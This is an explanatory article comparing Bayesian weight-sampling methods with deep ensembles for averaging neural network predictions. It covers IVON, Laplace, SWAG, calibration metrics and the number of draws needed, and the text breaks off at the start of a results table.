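# Averaging neural network predictions: fresh weight samples from a learned Gaussian posterior compared with fixed ensembles

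## Weights, posteriors and the average that both methods approximate

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into a prediction, such as a probability for each kind of object the photograph might show. The prediction depends on the network's weights, a long list of numbers that an optimisation procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a set of training examples. Modern networks have so many weights, often millions, that very different settings fit the same examples about equally well but give different predictions on new inputs. People ordinarily keep one setting, but averaging the predictions of several usually works better. Bayesian statistics, which expresses uncertainty about an unknown quantity as a probability distribution, defines the ideal average.

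### Training as a search for one setting

*Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Jospin, Laga and colleagues, 2020) describes the simplest architecture for practitioners. Each layer multiplies the list of numbers from the previous layer by a matrix, adds a second list of numbers (the biases) and applies a fixed nonlinear function. The weights, w, are all the entries of the matrices and biases together. A classification network ends in a softmax, which turns the raw outputs into positive numbers that sum to one. A network with weights w therefore defines a probability p(y|x,w) for every possible label y of an input x.

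Training lowers a loss, a single number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit the training examples. The usual loss for classification is the negative log-likelihood, which is the sum over training examples of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. A correct label given probability 0.9 adds 0.105 to the loss, and one given probability 0.1 adds 2.303. When the target is a number and the noise around it is Gaussian with constant width, the negative log-likelihood equals the squared error, up to constants.

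Practitioners commonly add a penalty on large weights, and this term too has a probabilistic reading. Suppose that before seeing any data one holds a distribution p(w) over the weights, the prior, in which every weight is normal with mean zero and standard deviation s. Then −log p(w) is the sum of the squared weights divided by 2s², plus a constant, which is the standard penalty. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, write the combined loss over N training examples as

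L(w) = −log p(w) − Σₙ log p(yₙ|xₙ,w)

The weights that minimise L are the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, the setting with the highest probability density given both the prior and the data. Without the prior term, the minimiser is the maximum likelihood estimate. Gradient descent reduces L by changing the weights in many small steps, and it reaches a low point that is not necessarily the lowest.

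### Bayes' rule and the posterior predictive

The MAP estimate is one point on a whole distribution. Bayes' rule gives that distribution, the posterior, for training data D:

p(w|D) = p(D|w) p(w) / p(D), where p(D) = ∫ p(D|w′) p(w′) dw′

The numerator is the prior times the likelihood, which is the probability of the training labels under weights w. The denominator, called the evidence, integrates this product over all possible weights so that the posterior integrates to one. Taking logarithms relates the posterior to the training loss, L(w) = −log p(w|D) − log p(D). Since log p(D) is constant in w, the loss surface is the log posterior turned upside down and shifted, and the minima of the loss are the maxima of the posterior.

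To predict the label of a new input x, a Bayesian averages over all settings and weights each by its posterior probability:

p(y|x,D) = ∫ p(y|x,w) p(w|D) dw

This average is the posterior predictive. Suppose there are only three possible weight settings, with posterior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that for one scan they give probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 that the tumour is malignant. The posterior predictive is 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.04 = 0.67, whereas the MAP setting alone gives 0.9.

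Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, describe ordinary training as a crude approximation of the same integral, with the posterior replaced by a spike at the MAP weights. The approximation is reasonable when the posterior is narrow and the predictions hardly vary across it. Wilson and Izmailov argue that this is usually not the case for neural networks, because the data leave the weights underspecified and different settings of the weights provide different plausible explanations of the data. They add that a region's contribution to the integral depends on its posterior mass, which is the density multiplied by the volume it covers. A broad, flat valley in the loss can therefore matter more than a deeper but narrow one.

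### Why nobody can compute the integral exactly

Computing the numerator of Bayes' rule for a single w takes one pass over the training data, but the denominator, p(D), requires a sum over all w. A grid with ten values per weight needs 1,000 evaluations for three weights and 10 to the power of one million for a million weights. The sum has no known closed form, because w enters the likelihood through many layers of nonlinear functions. Drawing random settings from the prior does not help either, because almost all of them fit the data so badly that they add almost nothing to the sum. Knowing p(D) would still leave the predictive integral, which runs over just as many dimensions.

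The shape of the posterior adds to the difficulty. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, describe it as complex and highly multimodal, meaning that it has many separate peaks. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods, over a long run, visit weight settings in proportion to their posterior probability. They need only the numerator, which is easy to compute, and not p(D). But they have to move between the peaks, and Sommer and Rügamer, who advocate these methods, concede that earlier versions often got stuck in low-probability regions or ran very slowly in high dimensions.

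What remains feasible is a finite average. Hauptvogel and Igel (2024), in *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles*, give the standard form, with M settings w₁ to w_M sampled from the posterior:

p(y|x,D) ≈ (1/M) Σₘ p(y|x,wₘ)

The posterior probabilities no longer appear as factors because more probable settings already occur more often in the sample. This finite average is called a Bayesian model average and is meant to approximate the posterior predictive. In practice, the M settings come from a substitute for the posterior, so the quality of the average depends on both the substitute and M.

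### Uncertainty about the weights and noise in the data

Hauptvogel and Igel point out that the two factors in the predictive integral represent different kinds of uncertainty. The factor p(y|x,w) represents aleatoric uncertainty, the noise in the data that would remain even if one knew the right weights. The posterior p(w|D) represents epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which weights are right.

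Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrates the first with a person who repeatedly measures a table with a ruler. The readings differ slightly, and taking more of them does not make the next one less noisy. For the second, he imagines a classifier trained on 100 photographs of dogs and one of a cat. It fails on many cats, and training it on more cat photographs would fix this.

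The averaged prediction alone can hide whether uncertainty comes from the data or the weights. Suppose two settings of the weights both give a photograph probability 0.5 of showing a cat. If one instead gives 0.99 and the other 0.01, the average is still 0.5, but the settings now contradict each other rather than agreeing that the picture is ambiguous. Entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is, separates the cases. Valdenegro-Toro takes the entropy of the averaged prediction as total uncertainty and the average of the individual entropies as the data's share, and attributes the remainder to the weights. The total is 1 bit in both cases. In the first, all of it comes from the data, while in the second, 0.08 bits come from the data and 0.92 from disagreement between the settings. The split is less clean in real networks. In his comparisons, some methods gave high values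 for both kinds of uncertainty at once, and the two were harder to separate in classification than in regression.

Only an average over several settings can register disagreement of this sort. A single network, however well trained, has nothing to disagree with.

### Basins

How much the weight settings disagree depends partly on where in weight space they lie. Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is a Single Basin?*, define a basin as the approximately convex region of low loss around a training solution. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, explain that the line has to be straight because earlier work had found curved low-loss paths between practically any two solutions, so allowing curves would put practically all solutions in one basin.

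The usual test walks along the line between two solutions w₁ and w₂ and records the loss barrier, the highest loss on the way minus the average loss at the ends:

barrier = max over t from 0 to 1 of L((1−t)w₁ + t·w₂) − ½[L(w₁) + L(w₂)]

Two solutions are in the same basin if the barrier between them is near zero, but "near" needs some care. In *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025) found cases in which the barrier was only 0.1 to 1 and accuracy along the line between the solutions still fell by up to 15%.

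Independent training runs usually end in different basins. Fort and colleagues found that the weight vectors of networks trained from different random starts are almost orthogonal, as two random vectors would be. Lion and colleagues trained five copies of ResNet-20, a small image network, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The copies had a mean accuracy of 93.01%, and averaging their predictions raised it to 94.43%. Averaging their weights in random proportions instead produced networks about 72 percentage points less accurate than the copies. Because networks with weights between the trained solutions are mostly useless, both methods average predictions rather than weights.

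Neyshabur and colleagues found no barrier between two networks that began from the same pre-trained weights, meaning weights from earlier training on a large general dataset. They did find a clear barrier between two networks trained from scratch, even when both began from identical random weights. On one set of photographs, the pre-trained pair ended 193 units apart in weight space and the pair trained from scratch ended 815 units apart. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) likewise reports that straight-line connections occur mainly between networks that share an early stretch of training or whose neurons were matched afterwards.

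Basins are hard to count because swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes w but not the function the network computes. A layer of 16 neurons has about 21 trillion such orderings, so every basin has a huge number of exact copies elsewhere in weight space. In very wide networks, independent runs may be landing in copies of the same basin. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, describe experiments in which relabelling the neurons of one network to match another removed the barrier between them at 16 to 32 times the ordinary width, but left large barriers at one or two times the ordinary width. When Lion and colleagues tried to align their five ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10, the loss from mixing weights fell from 72 points to between 15 and 26, so the networks were still far from sharing a single basin.

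The gain from averaging predictions is separate evidence that the runs differ in substance, because exact copies would make identical predictions and averaging them would give no gain. Hepburn and colleagues also found that networks from the same basin make the same mistakes more often than networks from different basins.

### Measuring the predictions

Valdenegro-Toro defines the few measures used to compare averaging methods. "Confidence" below means the probability given to the most likely class.

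| Measure | Definition | Example | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of inputs whose most probable class is correct | 9 right out of 10 gives 90% | Higher |
| Log score | Average natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer; its negative is the negative log-likelihood (NLL) | Probabilities 0.9 and 0.5 for two correct answers give −0.40, an NLL of 0.40 | Higher (NLL: lower) |
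| Brier score | Squared difference between predicted and true probabilities, averaged over the classes | A prediction of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 when the first class is correct gives (0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01)/3 = 0.047 | Lower |
| Calibration error (ECE) | Gap between confidence and accuracy within groups of similar confidence, averaged in proportion to group size | 60 predictions at confidence 0.9 with 80% right, and 40 at 0.6 with 60% right, give 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06 | Lower |
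| AUROC for out-of-distribution detection | Chance that a random unfamiliar input has a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one | Familiar inputs at 0.1 and 0.4, unfamiliar at 0.3 and 0.8: three of the four pairs are in the right order, so 0.75 | Higher; 0.5 is chance |

Some papers sum the Brier score over the classes instead of averaging it, which would make the example 0.14, so Brier scores from different papers are not always on the same scale.

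Out-of-distribution detection means spotting inputs unlike anything in the training set. In a typical test, researchers train a network on CIFAR-10 and then mix pictures from another collection, such as photographs of house numbers, into the test images. They may score each input by the entropy of the network's prediction. Foreign images that resemble the training data are much harder to spot, so the choice of collection matters a great deal.

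Some of these measures are more trustworthy than others. Accuracy ignores confidence, so a correct answer at 0.51 counts the same as one at 0.99. Calibration error can be gamed, as Valdenegro-Toro describes. A classifier that is right 70% of the time and assigns confidence 0.7 to every answer has zero calibration error, but its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. Calibration error also changes with the number of groups. The log score and the Brier score are proper scoring rules, meaning that in expectation only the true probabilities achieve the best value. The log score penalizes confident mistakes far more heavily than the Brier score does. Giving the correct answer a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6 to the total NLL, about as much as giving the correct answer 0.9 on 44 examples.

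The rest of the discussion covers two ways to approximate the posterior predictive. The first fits a Gaussian over the weights, draws new sets of weights from it, and averages their predictions. The second, called a deep ensemble, trains several networks independently from different random starts and averages the predictions of this fixed set.

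## How a Gaussian distribution over the weights is learned

Ordinary training learns one value for each weight. Fitting a Gaussian over the weights requires a mean and a standard deviation for each, but the usual loss has no term from which to learn the standard deviation. Several methods can learn both. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) presents one that works on large networks, an optimiser called Improved Variational Online Newton (IVON).

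### The variational objective

Instead of looking for weights with a low loss, IVON looks for a distribution q over the weights that minimises

λ E_q[ℓ(w)] + KL(q || p)

Here ℓ(w) is the average loss per training example, E_q is the average over weights drawn from q, and p is the prior. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q || p) is the average of log q(w) − log p(w) over the same draws. It is zero when q and p are identical and positive otherwise. The factor λ, the effective sample size, sets how much the data count relative to the prior. It is usually N, the number of training examples, so λℓ(w) is the total negative log-likelihood.

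For λ = N, substituting Bayes' rule into the objective gives KL(q || p(w|D)) − log p(D). The evidence p(D) does not depend on q, so an optimiser can bring q closer to the posterior without computing p(D). Khan (2025), in *Information Geometry of Variational Bayes*, credits Arnold Zellner with showing in 1988 that the minimiser is the exact posterior if q may be any distribution. The approximation comes from restricting q to Gaussians.

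Both terms are needed. With only the first, the best q is a spike at the weights with the lowest loss, as in ordinary training, and with only the second it is the prior, so the network learns nothing. Khan also splits the divergence into a penalty on large weights minus the entropy of q. The entropy term stops the Gaussian from collapsing to a point.

### Two numbers per weight

A general Gaussian over P weights has P means and P(P+1)/2 variances and covariances. For ResNet-50, an image network with 25.6 million weights, that is about 330 trillion numbers. IVON therefore uses a diagonal Gaussian, which treats the weights as independent and needs only a mean m and a standard deviation σ for each, or 51 million numbers in all. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) makes the same choice and describes the result as an infinite ensemble for twice the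 parameters of one network. The drawback is that a diagonal Gaussian cannot represent correlations between weights.

For a diagonal Gaussian and a zero-mean normal prior with variance v, the divergence has a closed form, which Abdennadher and Garner (2026) give in *Practical Bayesian Inference for Speech SNNs*. Each weight contributes

½ [(m² + σ²)/v − log(σ²/v) − 1]

With this formula one can find the best σ for a single weight by hand. Suppose that the average loss is a parabola in that weight with curvature h, meaning that its slope changes by h for each unit the weight moves. Averaging over a Gaussian of width σ then adds ½hσ² to the loss at the mean. IVON sets the prior through the weight decay δ, the strength of the standard penalty on large weights, which corresponds to a prior variance of 1/(λδ). The parts of the objective that involve σ are ½λ(h + δ)σ² − log σ, and setting the derivative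 to zero gives

σ = 1/√(λ(h + δ))

If λ = 50,000 (the number of training images in CIFAR-10), h = 0.01 and δ = 0.0001, then λ(h + δ) = 505 and σ is about 0.045. Halving σ would lower the combined expected loss and weight penalty by 0.37 but reduce the entropy by 0.69. Doubling σ would increase the entropy by 0.69 but raise the combined loss and penalty by 1.50.

| Curvature h | λ | σ (δ = 0.0001) |
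|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 | 0.447 |
| 0.001 | 50,000 | 0.135 |
| 0.01 | 50,000 | 0.045 |
| 0.1 | 50,000 | 0.014 |
| 0.01 | 5,000 | 0.141 |
| 0.01 | 500,000 | 0.014 |

A weight with zero curvature has no effect on the loss, and its σ equals the width of the prior. The more sharply the loss rises around a weight, the narrower its Gaussian. Multiplying λ by 100 makes every Gaussian ten times narrower. Since the prior variance is 1/(λδ), a larger λ at fixed δ also narrows the prior, so λ controls the width of the whole distribution. Shen and colleagues compare λ to a temperature, with a lower λ meaning a hotter, more spread-out q. They warn that too small a λ makes training unstable, while too large a λ makes the Gaussian so narrow that averaging over it gains little.

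### IVON step by step

In a real network nobody knows h in advance, and it changes as the weights move, so IVON estimates it during training. Shen and colleagues start m at the network's usual initial weights and h at a constant h₀. IVON then repeats the following steps, separately for every weight:

1. Draw w = m + σε, where ε is a random number from a standard normal distribution.
2. Compute the gradient ĝ of the loss on a small batch of training examples, at w rather than at m.
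3. Estimate the curvature as ĥ = ĝ × (w − m)/σ².
4. Blend ĝ into a running average g, and ĥ into the running average h.
5. Move the mean: m ← m − α(g + δm)/(h + δ), where α is the learning rate.
6. Set σ = 1/√(λ(h + δ)).

Step 3 estimates the second derivative from a single ordinary gradient. Suppose the loss is the parabola from before, with its minimum at 0.2, and the mean m is currently 0.3. A draw one standard deviation above the mean, at 0.3445, has a gradient of 0.001445 and gives ĥ = 0.0325. A draw one standard deviation below, at 0.2555, has a gradient of 0.000555 and gives ĥ = −0.0125. Both estimates are far off, but their average is 0.01, the true curvature. *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* (2025) attributes this to Stein's identity, by which the average of ĥ over a Gaussian equals the average curvature under that Gaussian. Shen and colleagues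 note that the estimate remains valid for networks whose loss has kinks and so has no second derivative at some points.

Estimates this noisy need a lot of averaging. Shen and colleagues typically keep a fraction β₂ = 0.99999 of the old h at each step, so the estimate of 0.0325 would move h from 0.01 to only 0.0100002. A run of negative estimates could still push h + δ below zero, where the formula for σ breaks down. IVON adds a correction to prevent this:

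h ← β₂h + (1 − β₂)ĥ + ½(1 − β₂)²(h − ĥ)²/(h + δ)

The last term keeps h + δ from falling below half its previous value in one step, however negative ĥ is. This correction comes from earlier work by Wu Lin and colleagues.

IVON updates the mean with a damped version of Newton's method, which divides the slope by the curvature to jump to the bottom of a parabola. In the example, the gradient at the mean is 0.001 and the full jump is (0.001 + 0.00003)/0.0101 = 0.102, which would take m from 0.3 to 0.198. This is slightly below 0.2 because the prior pulls the weight towards zero. IVON moves by a fraction α of the jump. Since 1/(h + δ) equals λσ², weights with wide Gaussians take larger steps than weights with narrow ones.

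IVON closely resembles Adam, the optimiser most people use for large networks, and its variant AdamW, which handles weight decay separately. Adam also divides a running average of the gradient by a second running average, but its second average tracks squared gradients, and Adam takes the square root of that average before dividing. IVON takes no square root and adds the random draw. It stores no more than Adam because it computes σ from h.

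Shen and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 that reached 92.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the curvature estimate in step 3, but 88.8% when they used Adam-style squared batch gradients in the same algorithm. Squaring each example's gradient separately gave 92.4%, but raised memory use from 363 to 645 megabytes.

### Three other routes to a Gaussian

Bayes by Backprop, the method of Blundell and colleagues, minimises the same objective by ordinary gradient descent on m and σ. To keep σ positive, it sets σ = log(1 + exp(ρ)) and trains ρ. Each step draws w = m + σε, evaluates log q(w) − log p(w) − log p(D|w), and computes the gradients for m and ρ. Both gradients reuse the gradient with respect to w that backpropagation computes.

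The method evaluates every term of the loss at a sampled set of weights, so the prior doesn't have to be Gaussian. Blundell and colleagues got their best results with a prior that mixes a wide and a narrow Gaussian. Training the widths of the prior along with the weights made the results worse, because these few parameters adapted quickly to the poor weights of early training and then kept the weights close to those values. Blundell and colleagues also divided the prior's penalty unevenly among batches, putting about half on the first batch of each pass through the data, a quarter on the second, and so on.

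In both algorithms, the product of gradient and noise, ĝ × ε, provides the information about σ. Bayes by Backprop uses each noisy product immediately to update ρ, while IVON averages the products over many thousands of steps and then computes σ from the formula. Khan points out that shifting the mean by 0.01 hardly changes a Gaussian of width 1 but moves a Gaussian of width 0.001 by ten times its width. A natural gradient accounts for this by measuring a step by how much it changes the distribution. Khan shows that every method for finding the best q has to solve for natural gradients, directly or indirectly, and he expects methods that ignore this geometry to be slower. Shen and colleagues compared IVON with Bayes by Backprop only on a small network because Bayes by Backprop is hard to apply to larger problems. This difficulty is consistent with Khan's expectation but does not show that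 ignoring the geometry is the cause. Shen and colleagues list noisy gradients and poor priors among the explanations others have proposed.

The Laplace approximation starts from a network that someone has already trained in the ordinary way. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, give the formula as

q(w) = N(w*, H⁻¹)

where w* is the MAP estimate and H is the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of the full training loss L at w*. The idea is to replace L with the parabola that matches it at w*. A parabola in L is a Gaussian in the posterior. H has as many entries as the square of the number of weights, so practitioners simplify it. They may keep only the diagonal, or treat only the last layer as uncertain and fix all the others at their trained values.

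For a single weight, Laplace and the variational objective give the same σ when the loss is an exact parabola, but different values when the curvature changes within the width of the Gaussian. Suppose the average loss in one weight is w⁴, which is almost flat near the minimum and steep farther out. The curvature at the minimum is zero, so Laplace with the earlier λ and δ gives the width of the prior, 0.447, and a weight drawn one standard deviation from the minimum raises the total loss by 2,000. The variational objective uses the average curvature under q and gives a σ of 0.036.

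SWAG, short for SWA-Gaussian, estimates q without second derivatives. In *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019) continue training a trained network with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic form of training on small random batches. They keep the learning rate constant and fairly high, so the weights move around the solution instead of settling. The mean of q is the average of the recorded weights, typically recorded once per pass through the data. The variance of each weight is the average of its squared values minus the square of its average. For example, a weight recorded at 0.28, 0.32, 0.30 and 0.34 has a mean of 0.31 and a standard deviation of 0.022.

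SWAG also keeps some of the correlations that a diagonal Gaussian discards. It stores the last K deviations from the running mean as the columns of a matrix D, and a draw is

w = mean + (1/√2) σz₁ + D z₂/√(2(K − 1))

where z₁ has one standard normal number per weight and z₂ has only K. The last term moves all weights at once along directions in which they moved together during training. The factors of √2 are there because both random terms already contain each weight's variance. Storage comes to K + 2 vectors the size of the network, or 22 for the K = 20 that Shen and colleagues used when they tested SWAG.

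The width of a SWAG Gaussian depends on how much the weights vary during SGD, and therefore on the learning rate. It does not depend on λ. Jordahn and colleagues chose the learning rate with the best log score on held-out data. A theory of SGD as a sampler inspired SWAG, but Maddox and colleagues found that the theory's assumptions fail for deep networks, so the case for SWAG is empirical.

| Method | Where the mean comes from | Where the spread comes from | Minimises the variational objective? |
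|---|---|---|---|
| IVON | Gradient steps taken at drawn weights | Running estimate of the average curvature under q | Yes |
| Bayes by Backprop | Gradient steps taken at drawn weights | Gradient descent on σ | Yes |
| Laplace | Ordinary training | Curvature at the trained weights | No |
| SWAG | Average of weights late in training | Scatter of those same weights | No |

Laplace and SWAG minimise the ordinary loss and fit a Gaussian around the result. This is convenient for anyone who already has a trained network, but the Gaussian's spread doesn't affect where training ends up. With the variational objective it does, because the expected loss includes ½hσ² for each weight. Training therefore favours flat regions, where q can stay wide without raising the expected loss much. *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* reports evidence of this in small networks,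 where IVON consistently settled at a lower sharpness, a measure of the steepest curvature, than the level typical of Adam.

### What training costs

Shen and colleagues describe IVON's time and memory requirements as nearly identical to AdamW's. Their measurements support this for image networks and somewhat less for language models. A ResNet-20 took 0.38 hours and 1.7 gigabytes of memory with either optimiser. Training the 125-million-weight version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, took 18.5 hours with IVON and 15.0 with AdamW, and the 355-million-weight version took 44.7 hours against 37.5. IVON thus took 19% to 23% longer on the language models and used 6% to 17% more memory. Shen and colleagues suspect that the extra sampling step and unoptimised code cause this overhead. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026), which applies IVON to reinforcement learning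 for language models, also attributes the overhead mainly to how the sampling is implemented. An earlier variational optimiser, VOGN, needed 0.68 hours for the same ResNet-20 because it squares the gradient of every example separately.

These figures are for one draw per training step. More draws reduce the noise in ĝ and ĥ, and Shen and colleagues found that they improve the result, but each draw needs its own gradient. When training already runs on several processors, each processor can use a different draw without extra computation.

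### Where training goes wrong

The initial curvature h₀ is the setting most likely to ruin a run. Shen and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with twelve values of h₀. The starting σ in the table follows from their λ of 50,000 and δ of 0.0002.

| h₀ | Starting σ | Accuracy | NLL | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.129 | 9.9% | 2.303 | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 0.044 | 86.7% | 0.448 | 0.102 |
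| 0.1 | 0.014 | 92.3% | 0.242 | 0.039 |
| 0.5 | 0.006 | 92.7% | 0.217 | 0.007 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 92.3% | 0.261 | 0.033 |

With h₀ at 0.001, the draws were so noisy that the network learned nothing, though its guesses are the best calibrated in the table. Above 0.1 the accuracy hardly changes, but the NLL and the calibration error still do. No single h₀ suits every problem, since the starting width also depends on λ. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photographs, Shen and colleagues used 0.05, which with the larger λ gives a starting σ of 0.004. *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* (2026) therefore recommends pairing a small h₀ with a large λ, and using a λ well above N when the dataset is very small.

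The slow averaging of h explains much of this sensitivity. The CIFAR-10 runs lasted 200,000 steps, and with β₂ = 0.99999 the starting value h₀ still has a coefficient of about 0.14 in the average at the end. For GPT-2, trained for 100,000 steps, the coefficient is about 0.37. Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned language models, which means training already trained models further on a new task. Their smallest dataset had about 2,500 examples. Ten passes through it in batches of 32 take roughly 780 steps, after which the coefficient of h₀ is still above 0.99. Unless the curvature estimates are very large, the width after such a short run is mostly the one the user chose.

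Batch normalisation causes a different problem. Many image networks have batch normalisation layers, which rescale their inputs by the mean and variance of the current batch during training and by saved running averages at test time. The right averages depend on the weights, so the saved ones are slightly wrong for a fresh draw. Maddox and colleagues recompute them after every draw from SWAG. Shen and colleagues report that IVON does not work well with batch normalisation, but do not establish why. They used a different kind of normalisation in their ImageNet network, and Jordahn and colleagues made the same substitution in their image networks. Abdennadher and Garner kept the layers in a speech-recognition network but froze the running averages, which they found more stable.

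The worst reported result for IVON comes from a very small problem. In *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)*, Herbrich, Schlosser and colleagues (2026) used IVON to train an 83-weight network on 200 noisy points from a curve, as a comparison for their own method of fitting Gaussians to weights. Only 26 of the 160 combinations of learning rate, β₂ and δ they tried reached a training NLL below 1.0. They then ran the best combination on 20 newly generated datasets, and IVON diverged on 14 of them, with its values growing until they were no longer valid numbers. On the other six, its median NLL outside the range of the training data was 2.11, compared with 0.79 for their own method over all 20.

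I would not read this as a failure rate for IVON in general. The best β₂ in the search was 0.9999, the largest value tried, and Shen and colleagues warn that this value can make training unstable. The search did not include h₀. If λ had its usual value of N, it was only 200, which allows very wide draws and may be why every successful combination had a δ of at least 0.1. Herbrich and colleagues also describe IVON as averaging squared gradients, which did worse in the ablation by Shen and colleagues, so they may have run a slightly different algorithm from the published one. Still, a user with a small dataset could easily make the same choices, and a diagonal Laplace approximation handled the task without a comparable search. Its median NLL outside the training range was 0.77, about the same as the new method's. Laplace draws no random weights during training, so sampling noise cannot destabilise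 the optimiser.

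## Averaging over fresh draws at prediction time

Training with IVON or a similar method leaves a mean m and a standard deviation σ for every weight. Predicting the label of an input x then takes three steps:

1. Draw S complete sets of weights from q. In each set, every weight equals its mean plus σ times a new standard normal number.
2. Run x through the network once with each set, including the final softmax.
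3. Average the S lists of class probabilities.

The result is a Bayesian model average that uses draws from q instead of the posterior. Storage stays at two numbers per weight because one can discard each draw after its pass. Computation grows with S, so 64 draws take 64 passes, compared with one for an ordinary network. In *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning*, Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues (2026) regard these repeated passes as the main remaining bottleneck, now that training a Gaussian takes about as much computation as training with AdamW.

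### Probabilities, scores and weights

Averaging the weights of many draws would give back m, so it is the same as using the mean weights alone. This takes one forward pass but ignores σ.

Averaging the scores, the network's raw outputs before the softmax, gives yet another result. *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (2022) points out that adding scores is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so one confident draw can override another. If two draws give "yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001, the average probability is 0.45, but averaging the scores gives 0.09. The posterior predictive is an average of probabilities, and averaged scores do not converge to it however many draws one takes.

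Averaged scores can still predict well. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) reports that averaging scores gave higher accuracy than averaging probabilities for every ensemble of two to eight networks on CREMA-D, a set of clips of actors expressing emotions. Those ensembles mixed networks for different kinds of input, such as sound and video, and the networks' confidence was not on a common scale. Calibrating each network before averaging closed part of the gap. Draws from one Gaussian share an architecture and an input, so this result may not apply to them.

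A yes/no classifier shows how the options differ. It turns a score z into a probability with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Suppose that over draws from q the score for one input is normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and that the mean weights also give a score of 2. (In a real network, the nonlinear layers can make the score at the mean weights differ from the mean score.) Using the mean weights or averaging the scores gives a probability of 0.88, while averaging the probabilities gives 0.84. When draws disagree about a confident prediction, averaging their probabilities makes it less confident, because the sigmoid flattens out near 1. Here, a draw with a score of 3 raises the probability by only 0.07, to 0.95, while a draw with a score of 1 lowers it by 0.15, to 0.73.

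### How many draws are enough

In this example, the probability from a single draw has a standard deviation of about 0.12. The standard error of an average over S independent draws is proportional to 1/√S, so it falls to about 0.03 at S = 16 and 0.016 at S = 64.

These errors go in both directions, but their effect on the log score does not cancel out. The logarithm is concave, so the average of several logarithms is lower than the logarithm of the average, a case of Jensen's inequality. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the average logarithm is −0.40, while the logarithm of their average, 0.7, is −0.36. An average over a few draws is a random number centred on the full average p, so its expected logarithm is below log p. *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles* (2020) analyses the same quantity for averages of n trained networks. To second order, the shortfall is

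V/(2Sp²)

where p is the full average probability of the correct answer and V is the variance of that probability between draws. Doubling the number of draws halves it. The shortfall is largest when the correct answer has a low probability. In the example, a single draw loses 0.01 on average if the answer is "yes" and 0.32 if it is "no".

The next table assumes that the full average is right, so that the answer is "yes" 84% of the time.

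| Prediction | Typical sampling error | Expected NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Mean weights | none | 0.438 |
| 1 draw | 0.125 | 0.494 |
| 4 draws | 0.062 | 0.447 |
| 16 draws | 0.031 | 0.436 |
| 64 draws | 0.016 | 0.433 |
| Unlimited draws | 0 | 0.432 |

The mean weights are overconfident here, but they have no sampling error, and it takes about ten draws to match them. This number depends on the values chosen for the example, but real networks behave similarly. Shen and colleagues found that averaging over draws improved GPT-2's perplexity (the exponential of its NLL per token) only with more than eight draws. Wieczorek and colleagues tested the ImageNet networks that Shen and colleagues had trained with IVON. The mean weights reached 77.2% accuracy, two draws 76.4% and four draws 76.9%. Two draws still lowered the calibration error from 0.035 to 0.012, so a small sample can improve calibration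 while reducing accuracy.

Published work still often uses few draws. *Large-scale Score-based Variational Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) computes its test NLL and calibration error from five draws. In the example above, averaging five draws would give a worse expected NLL than using the mean weights.

The number of draws needed also varies from input to input. Denoodt and Hess (2026), in *When Has a Bayesian Neural Network Sampled Enough?*, keep drawing until the most probable class is clear. After each draw, their method updates an interval for the average probability of every class, and it stops when the lower end for the leading class is above the upper end for all the others. These intervals form confidence sequences, which are built so that, with 95% probability, every interval contains the true average at every step. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals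 lack this guarantee, so checking them after each draw would make a false lead more likely.

They tested the rule on 1,000 photographs from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The network was a ResNet-18 with a diagonal Laplace approximation, and the rule could use at most 200 draws per photograph. The reference answer was the top-ranked class in a separate average over 1,000 draws.

| Draws per photograph | Agreement with the reference | Time per photograph |
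|---|---|---|
| 30 | 98.4% | 0.125 s |
| 136 | 99.8% | 0.566 s |
| 200 | 99.8% | 0.813 s |
| Adaptive, 48.6 on average | 99.8% | 0.253 s |

Half the photographs needed at most 24 draws, while about one in ten reached the limit of 200 without a clear leading class. The guarantee covers only sampling error, so a photograph can pass the test and still get the wrong label if q approximates the posterior poorly. It also covers only the choice of class, not the probabilities. Denoodt and Hess derive a similar rule for getting every probability within a set margin, but do not evaluate it.

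### Gains over the mean weights

Shen and colleagues compared predictions from the mean weights with predictions averaged over 64 draws from the same learned Gaussian. In the table, each cell gives the result for the mean weights first, and TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Network and data | Accuracy (%) | NLL | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
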